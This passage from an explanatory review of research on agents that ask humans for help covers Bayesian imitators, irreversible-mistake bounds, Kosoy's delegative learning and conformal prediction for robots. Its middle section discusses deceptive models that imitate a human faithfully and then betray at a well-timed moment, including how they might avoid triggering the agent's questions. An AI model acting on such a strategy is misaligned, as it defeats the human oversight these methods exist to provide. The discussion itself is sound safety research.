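Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a simulated version of the travel agency. Besides Michelin stars, each of the three clients has preferences about vegetarian dishes, unfamiliar local specialities and settings that look good on Instagram. As before, each of these 12 preferences applies every night, two nights out of three or one night out of three, which makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the travel agent. A client quits once the restaurants so far are more than 100 times likelier under some other set of preferences than under the client's own.

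Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the human for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. That is 1.5 percent of steps, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, because clients request a restaurant at only three steps in eight, or about 12,300 times a run. The imitator asked for help with about 4 percent of those requests.

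That is far better than the theorem guarantees, since its upper bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight.

One run shows how cautious the imitator was. After 1,000 steps, the leading model assigned a probability of 2/9 to a certain combination of features for one client. The imitator chose that combination with a probability of only 1/9, because one model in the top set assigned that lower figure, even though that model's posterior weight was roughly one in five million.

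The simulation is only modest evidence of safety. It followed 60 client relationships, and by the rule of three, 60 relationships without a loss rule out only a risk of loss above 5 percent per relationship. The clients' tastes also never changed, and the list of models included the true model of the travel agent from the start.

### When the human is not on the list

All the theorems depend on that last condition, realizability. Cohen and colleagues call it infeasible in many contexts, since a computer model of a person will always differ from the person.

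The travel agency's imitator can go wrong if the client wants a Michelin star on half of all nights, a frequency that no model on the list allows. The first night without a star rules out "every night". From then on, each answer with a star doubles the odds of "two nights out of three" against "one night out of three", and each answer without a star halves them. The odds wander at random until, after about 2,200 answers on average, one of the two models falls below the threshold. The imitator then has only one model of this preference, so it stops asking. It keeps recommending a star on the wrong share of nights and gets no new answers that could correct it.

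More generally, Bengio and colleagues note that when observations are independent and the true model is not among the candidates, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to it. Closeness is averaged over the data, so a model could be the closest because it fits thousands of ordinary emails, yet be badly wrong about the one request for a confidential contract. If none of the top models accounts for the possibility that a stranger is lying, they will all predict that the human would attach the contract, and the agent will not ask. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator would cause few disasters if the best model on its list caused few, but they do not prove it.

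The obvious remedy is a longer list, which in theory could contain every computer program that predicts actions and runs within a certain time, with shorter programs given more weight. But each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight, so a true model 1,000 bits long would start with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. If α shrinks in proportion to w, the limit on asking grows with the fourth power of 1/w. The designers also have to estimate w without knowing which model is true, and the paper offers no general method for that.

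Cohen and colleagues suggest that the agent begin by watching the demonstrator. If each observation halves the combined weight of the wrong models, 40 observations raise the true model's probability from one in a trillion to about one half. Watching first fails if the wrong models agree with the demonstrator almost all the time and each departs at a different moment, because each observation then removes very little of their weight.

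### When people treat the agent differently

The theorem about disasters also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that the environment must respond to an action in the same way whether the agent or the human chose it. This condition fails if a client negotiates harder after realising that software writes the emails. It also fails if the agent's own replies go out at once but those that need the representative wait until the next morning.

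The demonstrator has to be fair too, meaning that the representative's choices must not depend on who handled the earlier steps. That may be hard to achieve, because a representative who sees only one email in 25 may lose track of the client and answer less well than someone who wrote the whole correspondence. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, made the related point in the 2021 debate that a human's action and the same action by an AI are physically different events, and an attacker might exploit the difference.

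### Could a deceptive model take control?

A list of models long enough to include one that matches the human may also include dangerous ones. Some programs that predict human behaviour well might work by simulating an intelligent agent with its own goals. Such a deceptive model would predict the human correctly for years, then give a high probability to a harmful action at a moment that suited those goals. The title of Cohen's post refers to this concern as inner alignment, the problem of making sure that training does not select a system that performs well in training while pursuing some other goal.

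Bayes' rule cannot eliminate such a model in advance. As long as it makes the same predictions as the true model, the ratio of their weights doesn't change. If the prior favours the deceptive model by a factor of 1,000, it keeps that advantage until it first makes a different prediction.

Researchers disagree about whether the prior would favour it. Christiano has argued that a simplicity prior might, because a simple program could simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could guess that someone is using their universe to make predictions, and send out data that match ours until a well-timed "mistake" helps them. Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject this argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. The beings would have to pick our world at random from a range of important and exploitable ones. Cohen and Hutter argue that a program could draw from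 that range directly, and would be simpler because it would not have to simulate the beings. They add that if the explanation involving the beings were the simpler one, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

Cohen made a related argument in the 2021 debate. He said that a deceptive model has to work out what the human would do and also decide when to betray, so the part that works out what the human would do must be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that a part is not always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a much longer one and run it, just as a short program can print a million digits of pi. Neither has a proof, and the size of the deceptive models' advantage remains a guess.

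The imitator does not need to settle the matter, because it acts on the lowest probability that any model in its top set gives an action. If the true model is in that set and gives the harmful action zero probability, the imitator will not take that action, even if 1,000 deceptive models in the set give it 99 percent. Those models can only make the imitator ask. The representative's answer then reduces their weight, because they gave the right action at most 1 percent.

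But the veto works only if α is small enough to keep the honest model in the top set, however heavily the prior favours its rivals. It also doesn't help much when the human might reasonably take either of two actions. Suppose the representative is equally likely to offer a call or a price list, and a deceptive model puts the chances at 90 and 10 percent. The imitator uses the lower figure for each action, 50 and 10 percent, and asks the remaining 40 percent of the time. Counting the representative's answers, clients are offered a call 70 percent of the time instead of 50. Each answer typically cuts the deceptive model's weight relative to the honest one by about 40 percent, so the effect doesn't last, but many such models could each have this effect in turn.

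Kosoy pointed out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless model. If the model that blocks harmful actions drops out of the top set after the harmless first half of a plan, its replacement may permit the second half. The theorem avoids this by requiring the same true model to stay in the top set throughout.

### How many questions would the veto cost?

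Christiano's main objection was that the agent would ask too many questions. In one example, there are N equally plausible models, one of them true, and N decisions. On one decision, all the false models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one false model fails to predict the right action. The agent can't tell in advance which decision is dangerous, so it has to ask every time. The true model's weight, w, is 1/N here, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. In ordinary Bayesian prediction, the total error grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion, which would make asking even 1/w questions hopeless.

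Kosoy sketched a way for the agent to ask less often when the human has two possible actions and always does the same thing in the same situation. The designers assume that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the deceptive models together have at most ε. They drop every model with a prior weight below δ. At each decision, the agent adds up the prior weights of the remaining models that predict each action. It acts if one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if no remaining model predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks.

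At first, the agent asks only when the remaining models are almost evenly split, so each answer eliminates about half of their weight. After that, each answer eliminates at least one model with a weight of at least δ. The number of questions is therefore roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a billion, that is about 20 + 1,000 questions.

Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions in the simple case, but expected ε²/δ² questions when the human's choices are partly random. Deceptive models could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of contradicting the human outright. In the example, 1,000 questions would become a million. Christiano also thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If an accurate model of a person takes a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if an honest one needed 100 more bits than a deceptive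 one, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model needs fewer bits than the deceptive one.

Cohen also doubted that deceptive models would spread out their betrayals. Some moments are better for a betrayal than others, so many models would pick the same ones, and a single answer from the human would then expose them all. Spreading out would help the models as a group by using up the human's patience, but a model that exposed itself early would gain nothing from that. Christiano replied that the agent is likely to ask when many models betray at once, so competent models would avoid those moments and look for ones when it would not ask. Cohen answered that no such moments exist as long as the true model is in the top set, since any serious disagreement makes the agent likely to ask.

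Cohen's answer seems right about safety but not about the burden on the human. If the true model stays in the top set, deceptive models cannot cause a forbidden action, no matter when they diverge from the true model. But the timing of those divergences determines how often the human has to answer the agent's questions, and the theorem's upper limit on that is far too high to be reassuring.

### From a list of models to a neural network

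No one can run the imitator in its current form on a realistic list of models. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) discuss using the same imitator to restrain reward-seeking agents, but they call the imitator intractable and say they lack the tools to test it. A practical version would have to approximate the top set with a few trained networks.

Kosoy suggested several ways to do this, such as training a population of networks from different starting points and checking how well they agree. Evan Hubinger objected that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. If they all share a flaw, they will not disagree when it matters, and the veto will fail. Hubinger also argued that ordinary training searches for one good model near where it started, so it may never find an honest model even if one exists among the possibilities. Christiano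 objected that efficient systems probably run one hypothesis most of the time, and running many at every step would multiply the computation needed for each action.

In their 2025 paper, Cohen and Hutter argue that training would be unlikely to produce a deceptive network. During training, the deceptive part of such a network would only approve the output of the part that imitates humans. A constant could do the same, so training should replace the deceptive part or put it to better use. They also see little reason for such a part to model a world that persists after the next weight update. Hubinger had argued in 2021 that a system able to read text from the internet could work out whether it was still in training. Cohen and Hutter concede that their argument about replacement is not conclusive, and it provides no probability to use instead of α/w.

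The Bayesian approach requires a prior that contains the true model and a posterior that a computer can calculate or approximate. Plaut and colleagues describe both requirements as tricky, and their own agent decides when to ask for help without using a posterior.

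## How many questions must an agent ask to avoid irreparable mistakes?

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show the limits of trial and error. An agent faces two untried actions, one of which brings high reward forever and the other low reward forever. The agent has no evidence about which is which, so it has to guess, and it can't recover from a wrong guess.

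*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version with two possible worlds. In one, action A earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action B leads to a state where the agent never earns anything again. In the other, A and B swap roles. Every algorithm does badly in at least one of the two. Kosoy calls the inescapable state a trap, and notes that algorithms with the usual broad guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

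Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming that mistakes are recoverable. Some define regret so that an agent already trapped in a disastrous state counts as a success, because no action available to it is better than any other. Designers who don't assume mistakes are recoverable have to give the agent outside information, either through safety rules or through someone it can ask. The second option raises the question of how often the agent must ask.

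### Why the total risk has to vanish

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or queries the demonstrator. The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. An action's payoff is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of surviving the whole task. The agent's regret is the demonstrator's chance of survival minus the agent's.

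The agent never observes these payoffs and learns only from the demonstrator's answers. For example, if a sales agent sends a dangerous email that happens to cause no harm, it does not find out how dangerous the email was.

Learning theorists usually accept average regret per step that shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer. That standard would permit an added 1/√T risk of an irreparable mistake at each of T steps. Over 10,000 emails, the risk is 1 percent per email, and the chance of getting through all of them without such a mistake is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Over a million emails, the risk per email falls to 0.1 percent, but the chance of avoiding a mistake also falls, to about 3 in 10⁴³⁵.

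Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as tasks get longer. This requirement compares separate tasks of different lengths. Risk still accumulates within each task, but an agent that knows it has a longer task ahead can be more cautious from the first step.

### Borrowing advice from similar situations

The agent also needs a way to apply an answer beyond the exact situation in which it asked. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If the agent is in situation x and takes the action the demonstrator would take in situation x′, its payoff differs from that of the demonstrator's own action in x by at most

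L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. Suppose that situations are order sizes and L is 0.001 per seat. An agent that treats an order for 53 seats as the representative would treat one for 50 then adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

The assumption allows the demonstrator to act differently in two similar situations, as long as mistaking one for the other does little harm. An agent that relies on local generalization needs only to measure distances, whereas the Bayesian imitator weighs a list of models.

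### A world too fine-grained to learn

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with local generalization, an agent whose rate of asking shrinks towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if there are no limits on what the demonstrator's policy can be.

In an example of their construction, a task has 100 million steps, and each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into a million equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, while the other is safe at the edges but carries a risk of one in two million in the middle. A coin toss for each section determines which action is safe. The risk rises and falls gradually, so local generalization holds with L equal to 1.

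An answer about one section gives no information about any other. With 10,000 questions, the agent learns the safe action in at most 1 percent of sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in four million, but the agent makes about 50 million wrong guesses, so its chance of survival is about four in a million. The demonstrator, who knows the result of every coin toss, is certain to survive.

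An agent that asked once in each section would be safe here, and would ask on only 1 percent of steps. The theorem holds because the number of sections can depend on how often the agent asks. There must be many more sections than questions, so that most sections contain no question, but far fewer sections than steps, so that the small risks add up. If there were as many sections as steps, even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61 percent chance of surviving. For any rate of asking that shrinks towards zero, some number of sections meets both conditions once the task is long enough. The theorem holds even if the agent knows L and every situation it will meet.

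### When the human follows a learnable rule

Real demonstrators are more predictable than a million coin tosses. Plaut and colleagues' positive theorem assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two ways.

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules that give a discount on orders above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. For any single order, some of these rules give a discount and some don't, but no rule gives a discount on an order of 10 seats and refuses one on an order of 80. The class of coin-toss policies in the example above has a VC dimension of one million.

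The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. The learner must predict each answer before seeing it, and some rule in the class must fit all the answers. For cut-offs on orders of up to 1,000 whole seats, an opponent can force only nine mistakes, because each mistake can halve the remaining possibilities. If order size could be any fraction, the opponent could keep halving them forever, so the dimension would be infinite.

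An opponent needs great precision to do this, and a condition called smoothness rules out that precision. Under smoothness, the opponent can only set the odds of each situation, and cannot make any set of situations more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all situations were equally likely. If σ is 0.01, the opponent can make orders near the cut-off up to 100 times more common, but cannot aim at one exact size.

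The theorem applies if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are smooth. These are the conditions under which learning is possible when mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues showed that adding a demonstrator and local generalization is enough to make learning possible when mistakes can be fatal.

Their algorithm begins with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives every policy the same weight. At each step it does the following:

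1. With a small fixed probability, it queries the demonstrator whether or not the situation is familiar. It then lowers the weight of every policy that predicted the answer wrongly.
2. If it does not make such a check, it picks a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and notes the action this policy proposes.
3. It searches its record for the most similar situation in which the demonstrator took the proposed action.
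4. If even that situation is too far away, it queries the demonstrator and adds the answer to the record. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weighting scheme is a version of a standard algorithm called Hedge. The search for a precedent depends on the proposed action as well as the situation. If the agent is about to offer a discount on 45 seats, an answer about a similar order counts only if the representative gave a discount on it.

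Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the search for a precedent limits the harm from each one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, when each situation is a single number, a task of a million steps involves roughly 100 mistakes, each adding at most about 0.0001 × L to the risk. If L is 1, the total added risk is at most about 1 percent. As the task gets longer, the number of mistakes grows but the harm from each shrinks faster, so the total approaches zero.

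The agent asks roughly 100,000 questions in this example. Most are random checks, which it needs to learn the rule, and about 10,000 come from unfamiliar situations.

When each situation is a single number, Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm whose bound has no hidden constants. The agent divides the number line into short intervals, asks once in each interval it visits, and reuses the answer there. After using an interval many times, the agent splits it in half and asks again. Suppose the representative's policy is a single cut-off, order sizes run from 0 to 1, and L is 1. Over a million orders, 100,000 questions are enough to keep the added risk of catastrophe below 1 percent. Over a billion orders, about 3.2 million questions are enough, or one in every 316 orders.

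Both algorithms stop working if a single mistake can be fatal no matter how close the precedent is. Suppose that the representative does the usual thing in all but one of a million sections, and that doing the usual thing in that section is ruinous. Such policies form a simple class, with a VC dimension of only 2. But over 100 million steps, the exceptional section comes up about 100 times, and an agent that asks 10,000 questions has at most a 1 percent chance of asking in it. If the agent does the usual thing wherever it hasn't asked, it is almost certain to ruin the firm. Plaut and colleagues proved that without local generalization, no agent whose rate of asking falls toward zero can avoid this.

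The theorem also requires realizability. Without it, the search for a precedent still limits the harm from each mistake, but the number of mistakes may grow in proportion to the length of the task.

### When actions change what happens next

The model above compares the agent and the demonstrator in the same sequence of situations, so it does not account for whether the demonstrator would have reached better ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to Markov decision processes, in which each action affects which situation comes next. The agent and the demonstrator start from the same place but can then reach different situations, and regret is the difference in the reward they collect. If the demonstrator goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is almost as large as possible.

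The number of situations may be infinite, and some mistakes may be irreversible. The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** Take any algorithm that learns from seeing the right action after every step. Let it ask at random on an average of k steps out of T, and learn only from those. The limit on its mistakes becomes the old limit for a task of k steps, multiplied by T/k.
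2. **From few mistakes to little danger.** Add the search for a precedent, so that the agent asks whenever its proposed action has none nearby.
3. **From little danger to high reward.** Leave the algorithm as it is. The agent never sees payoffs, so the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore choose payoffs that reflect where the demonstrator's action would lead. An agent with almost no total regret under all such payoffs reaches nearly the same situations as the demonstrator, and so earns nearly the same reward.

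The third step multiplies the limit on regret by T+1. The total shortfall in reward may therefore grow, but the average shortfall per step still approaches zero. The rate at which the agent asks questions also approaches zero, but how quickly it falls depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. To have answers a tenth of a unit apart, the agent needs about ten on a line of length one, 100 in a unit square and ten billion in a ten-dimensional unit cube.

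The table shows how long a task must be before the theorems guarantee that the agent asks on at most a tenth of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The extension's algorithm asks less often than the original but allows more risk. At the task lengths shown, the limit on added risk is about 1 percent for the original algorithm and 10 percent for the extension's.

| Dimensions (n) | Steps needed, original algorithm | Steps needed, later algorithm |
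|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 10²² | 10¹² |
| 10 | 10⁴² | 10²² |

At 1,000 emails a day, 10²² steps would take about 27 million billion years. Numerical encodings of text usually have hundreds of dimensions. The bounds on the number of questions are upper limits, so an agent might need far fewer if the situations it meets resemble one another. The agent in these proofs starts with no demonstrations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* suggests that initial data could improve the bounds considerably, and an imitation agent normally has some, such as the representative's old emails.

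### Using the human to learn what is safe

Kosoy had already proved a guarantee for irreversible environments in 2019, under different assumptions. Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and what the demonstrator might do. The world has a finite number of situations. The demonstrator must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must have at least a small probability ε of taking one of the best long-run actions.

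The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and for a while follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, η. Before each action, it checks whether the demonstrator has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent treats the action as safe, because the demonstrator never enters traps. If not, it delegates the choice to the demonstrator.

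The demonstrator's choice is always informative in such cases, because when the agent delegates its preferred action, it gives a probability of at least η to hypotheses in which the demonstrator might well take that action, and at least η to hypotheses in which the demonstrator never would. Each answer therefore removes some of the agent's limited initial uncertainty. With N equally likely hypotheses, the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N / (ηε), however long the task. For 1,000 hypotheses, an ε of 0.1 and an η of one in 100,000, that is about seven million. With these values, the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis. To make its regret vanish as the planning horizon grows, Kosoy's agent must use a smaller η for longer horizons, so the number of delegations grows with the fourth root of the horizon.

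This agent uses the demonstrator's behaviour only to find out which actions are safe. It doesn't imitate the demonstrator, so it can eventually do better. It therefore matters whether the demonstrator never takes an action or only rarely takes it. Suppose the representative has a one-in-a-billion chance of offering a ruinous discount. Once every remaining hypothesis allows for that chance, the discount counts as safe, and the agent may offer it every time if it wrongly believes that the discount pays. The Bayesian imitator would offer it about as rarely as the representative does.

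The limit to a finite number of situations also matters. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* points out that an agent with enough time could ask for help in every one of them, but a real agent rarely encounters exactly the same situation twice.

### Is there a distance that tracks danger?

An agent that relies on local generalization has to recognise which situations are similar in ways that matter for safety. Suppose the sales agent has learned to send a client's contract when the client asks for it. It then gets the same request from an address that differs from the client's by one letter. By most measures of text similarity, the two emails are almost identical, so the agent follows the precedent and sends the contract to an impostor. Local generalization could still hold with an enormous L, but the limit on added risk is proportional to L, so it would be too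 large to be useful.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* discusses a similar case. On an X-ray, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a measure of similarity based on size alone would fail, but a better one would treat the two spots as very different. The paper argues that the agent only needs to detect when a situation is far from every relevant precedent, which should be easier than constructing such a measure.

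This reply shows that a suitable distance measure can exist, but that is a weak requirement, because a measure that puts every situation far from every other also satisfies local generalization. An agent using that measure would ask all the time. A useful detector has to separate the impostor's email from the client's without treating every new email as unfamiliar. To do that, it must already reflect some of what makes an email dangerous, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn from the human. The paper acknowledges that its proof requires perfect distances and that perfect detection of unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem.

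### Learning with nobody to ask

Plaut and colleagues listed learning without a mentor as future work when they presented their theorem in 2025. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) takes up that problem. Its agent has a policy that works well in familiar situations, and at each step it either follows this policy or abstains. If it abstains, it earns nothing and learns nothing. If it follows the policy, it can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. It then sees the result, with some random error, so it can learn from mistakes that it survives.

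Liaw and Plaut measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from a central point where the policy is known to be beneficial, and assume that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. They prove that if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that acts on its first step however unfamiliar the situation is can have an infinite expected loss. But caution is not always enough. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the policy might earn a reward of 1 at each step or cause a huge loss the first time the agent uses it, and the agent cannot safely find out which.

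The algorithm abstains whenever the distance exceeds the natural logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million steps and 21 for a billion. It divides the region inside that limit into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the results show, with high confidence, that doing so is harmful there. The average regret approaches zero if the situations keep coming from the same distribution, though again very slowly when there are many dimensions.

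The guarantee depends on what counts as irreparable. If L is 1, an agent that makes a mistake inside the limit loses at most about 14 in a task of a million steps, which it can recover in 14 good steps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model any loss becomes tolerable if the task is long enough. This makes sense for money, but a surgical robot cannot make up for a patient's death by performing more operations.

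## What does a conformal guarantee promise about an agent's actions?

The proofs about agents that ask for help assume that the human's true policy is on a list of candidates, and some also need a distance measure that tracks danger. Conformal prediction needs neither. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it in the late 1990s as a way to turn the output of any predictive model into a set of candidate answers. For an imitation agent, the set contains the human's own choice with a probability that the designers pick in advance, such as 95 percent. Statisticians call this probability coverage. (Researchers on selective classification use the same word for the answer rate, the share of cases in which the agent acts.)

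### From nine emails to a prediction set

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The designers train a model in the usual way. They then collect a calibration set, which consists of human choices that the model did not see in training, and do the following:

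1. For each calibration example, they compute a score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the action the human took. A high score means that the model gave the human's choice a low probability.
2. They pick α, the miss rate they will tolerate. With n examples, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
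3. In a new situation, they compute a score for every possible action. The prediction set contains each action whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the calibration set holds nine of the sales representative's emails, and the model gave the representative's choices probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives scores from 0.05 to 0.90. If α is 20 percent, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, so the prediction set contains every action with a probability of at least 0.30. The agent acts if the set contains exactly one action and asks otherwise.

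| New email | Offer a call | Send a price list | Offer a discount | Decline | Prediction set | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Call | Offer a call |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Call, price list | Ask |
| Third | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Empty | Ask |

Coverage can be proved by ranking the score of whatever the representative would do in the new email together with the nine calibration scores. If the ten emails are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions. The prediction set misses the representative's choice only if the new score comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20 percent. Ties can only make a miss less likely. In general, coverage is at least 1−α, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*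 (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that without ties it exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is bad. If the model's probabilities were random noise, the sets would be random collections of actions, but still large enough to include the representative's choice 80 percent of the time. A bad model therefore makes the agent ask more often.

The 80 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn, but they have only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of true coverage across such sets. With nine independent emails and α at 20 percent, about 7 percent of calibration sets give a true coverage below 60 percent. With 999 emails, the standard deviation of the coverage is only about 1.3 percentage points. Vovk (2012) shows in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* how designers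 can allow for this variation by calibrating at an α slightly lower than their target.

An imitator that asks whenever its prediction set does not contain exactly one action can, as under Chow's rule, keep asking forever about choices that are partly random. If every client of the travel agency wants a Michelin-starred restaurant on two nights out of three, and the model has learned this perfectly, then at an α of 10 percent every prediction set contains both options, so the imitator asks every time.

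### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used this method to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The language model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and KnowNo uses the probability of each letter to compute the scores. (The probability of a whole written plan would be a poor score because it depends heavily on the plan's length.)

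If the prediction set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, a person picks the right one, or halts the robot if the right one is missing. As long as the person answers correctly and the robot can physically do what it plans, the robot fails only if the set omits the right option, so 85 percent coverage means that the robot completes at least 85 percent of its tasks.

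For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole tasks. A task's score comes from the step where the language model gave the right action its lowest probability. The robot uses the threshold calculated from these scores at every step of a new task, and the guarantee covers the whole task. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples and adjusted α so that the target would hold with 99 percent confidence for the calibration set they had drawn.

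Tests of KnowNo used a mobile robot in an office kitchen and a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes.

| | Sorting food (several steps) | Kitchen tasks (one step) |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks | 74% | 76% |
| Requests for help | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks | 67% of tasks |
| Completed tasks if the robot never asks | 38% | 51% |

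The plans met both targets. In the kitchen, however, the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks, because the guarantee does not cover physical errors such as dropping a bottle. Even with a target that allowed one task in four to fail, a person had to step in during 92 percent of the sorting tasks. A simpler method, which added options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, asked for help in 81 percent of kitchen tasks, compared with KnowNo's 67 percent, for the same rate of correct plans.

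Ren and colleagues also repeated the kitchen test without the physical robot, using GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The rate of correct plans stayed at 87 percent, but the rate of requests for help rose to 86 percent. As the theory predicts, using a weaker model led to more requests for help but did not reduce coverage.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions robots ask. Ordinary conformal methods aim for a small average set, but a robot can act without asking only when its set contains exactly one option. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) aims directly for more of these single-option sets. It often cuts the share of sets with any other number of options by about 20 percent, while the average set grows only slightly. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model to produce smaller sets, and its robots asked for help less often than those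 using earlier methods. *CommCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to language-model agents that coordinate by exchanging messages.

### How often is the agent wrong when it acts?

KnowNo's success rate includes the tasks where a person chose the action. A firm that lets an agent send emails unsupervised needs to know how often the agent is wrong when it doesn't ask for help, and coverage gives much less information about that.

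Suppose α is 5 percent and the agent handles 1,000 emails. About 50 prediction sets will miss the representative's choice. If the agent acts on only 200 emails, and the sets for the other 800 all contain the right action, all 50 misses are among the 200, so a quarter of the emails the agent sends on its own are wrong. In general, if the agent acts in a share r of cases, up to α/r of its actions may be wrong.

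The bound gets worse as the agent becomes more cautious. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an example with two possible diagnoses and 90 percent coverage. The program could give a single correct diagnosis for 80 percent of patients, a single wrong one for 10 percent and both diagnoses for the remaining 10 percent. It could also give both diagnoses for 90 percent and a single wrong one for 10 percent. Coverage is 90 percent either way, but in the second case the program is wrong whenever it gives only one diagnosis.

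When there are only two possible actions, the error rate has an exact formula. A set with both actions cannot miss and an empty set always does, so the remaining misses must come from sets with one action. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, show that the error rate among the agent's actions is therefore

(α − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one action.

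Designers can estimate how often single-action sets are wrong without knowing the right answers. If α is 5 percent, about 50 of 1,000 new emails should produce sets that miss the right action. If 10 of the 1,000 sets are empty, which always counts as a miss, and 200 contain one action, the estimated error rate for single-action sets is (50 − 10)/200, or 20 percent. With more than two possible actions, sets containing several actions can also miss, so the formula gives an upper limit.

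Real agents may do much better than the worst case. On images of skin lesions, Mehrtens and colleagues found that prediction sets with a single diagnosis were right more often than the overall target, because the network was most confident in these cases. But *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset where the target error rate α was 1 percent and more than 30 percent of the sets containing only "active" were wrong. If overall coverage held, such sets made up at most about 3 percent of the total, so many of them could be wrong without lowering average coverage much.

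Jin and Ren propose recalibrating for the selected cases. When a new email produces a set with one action, the designers keep only the calibration emails that the same rule would have selected had they arrived in its place. They compute a new threshold from those emails, and the new set has coverage of at least 1−α among selected emails. But if some of the new sets contain two actions and the agent asks about them, the emails it still acts on are again a selection, and the α/r problem returns within that smaller group.

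Mehrtens and colleagues recommend dropping prediction sets for this purpose. Designers can instead use the calibration data to find a confidence level above which the model's top answers are accurate enough, and guarantee that accuracy with, say, 95 percent statistical confidence. This is the cap on average error from selective classification, and it bounds the quantity the firm cares about. But it can require a lot of data. On one set of tissue images, Mehrtens and colleagues could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

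### Why coverage can fail where it matters most

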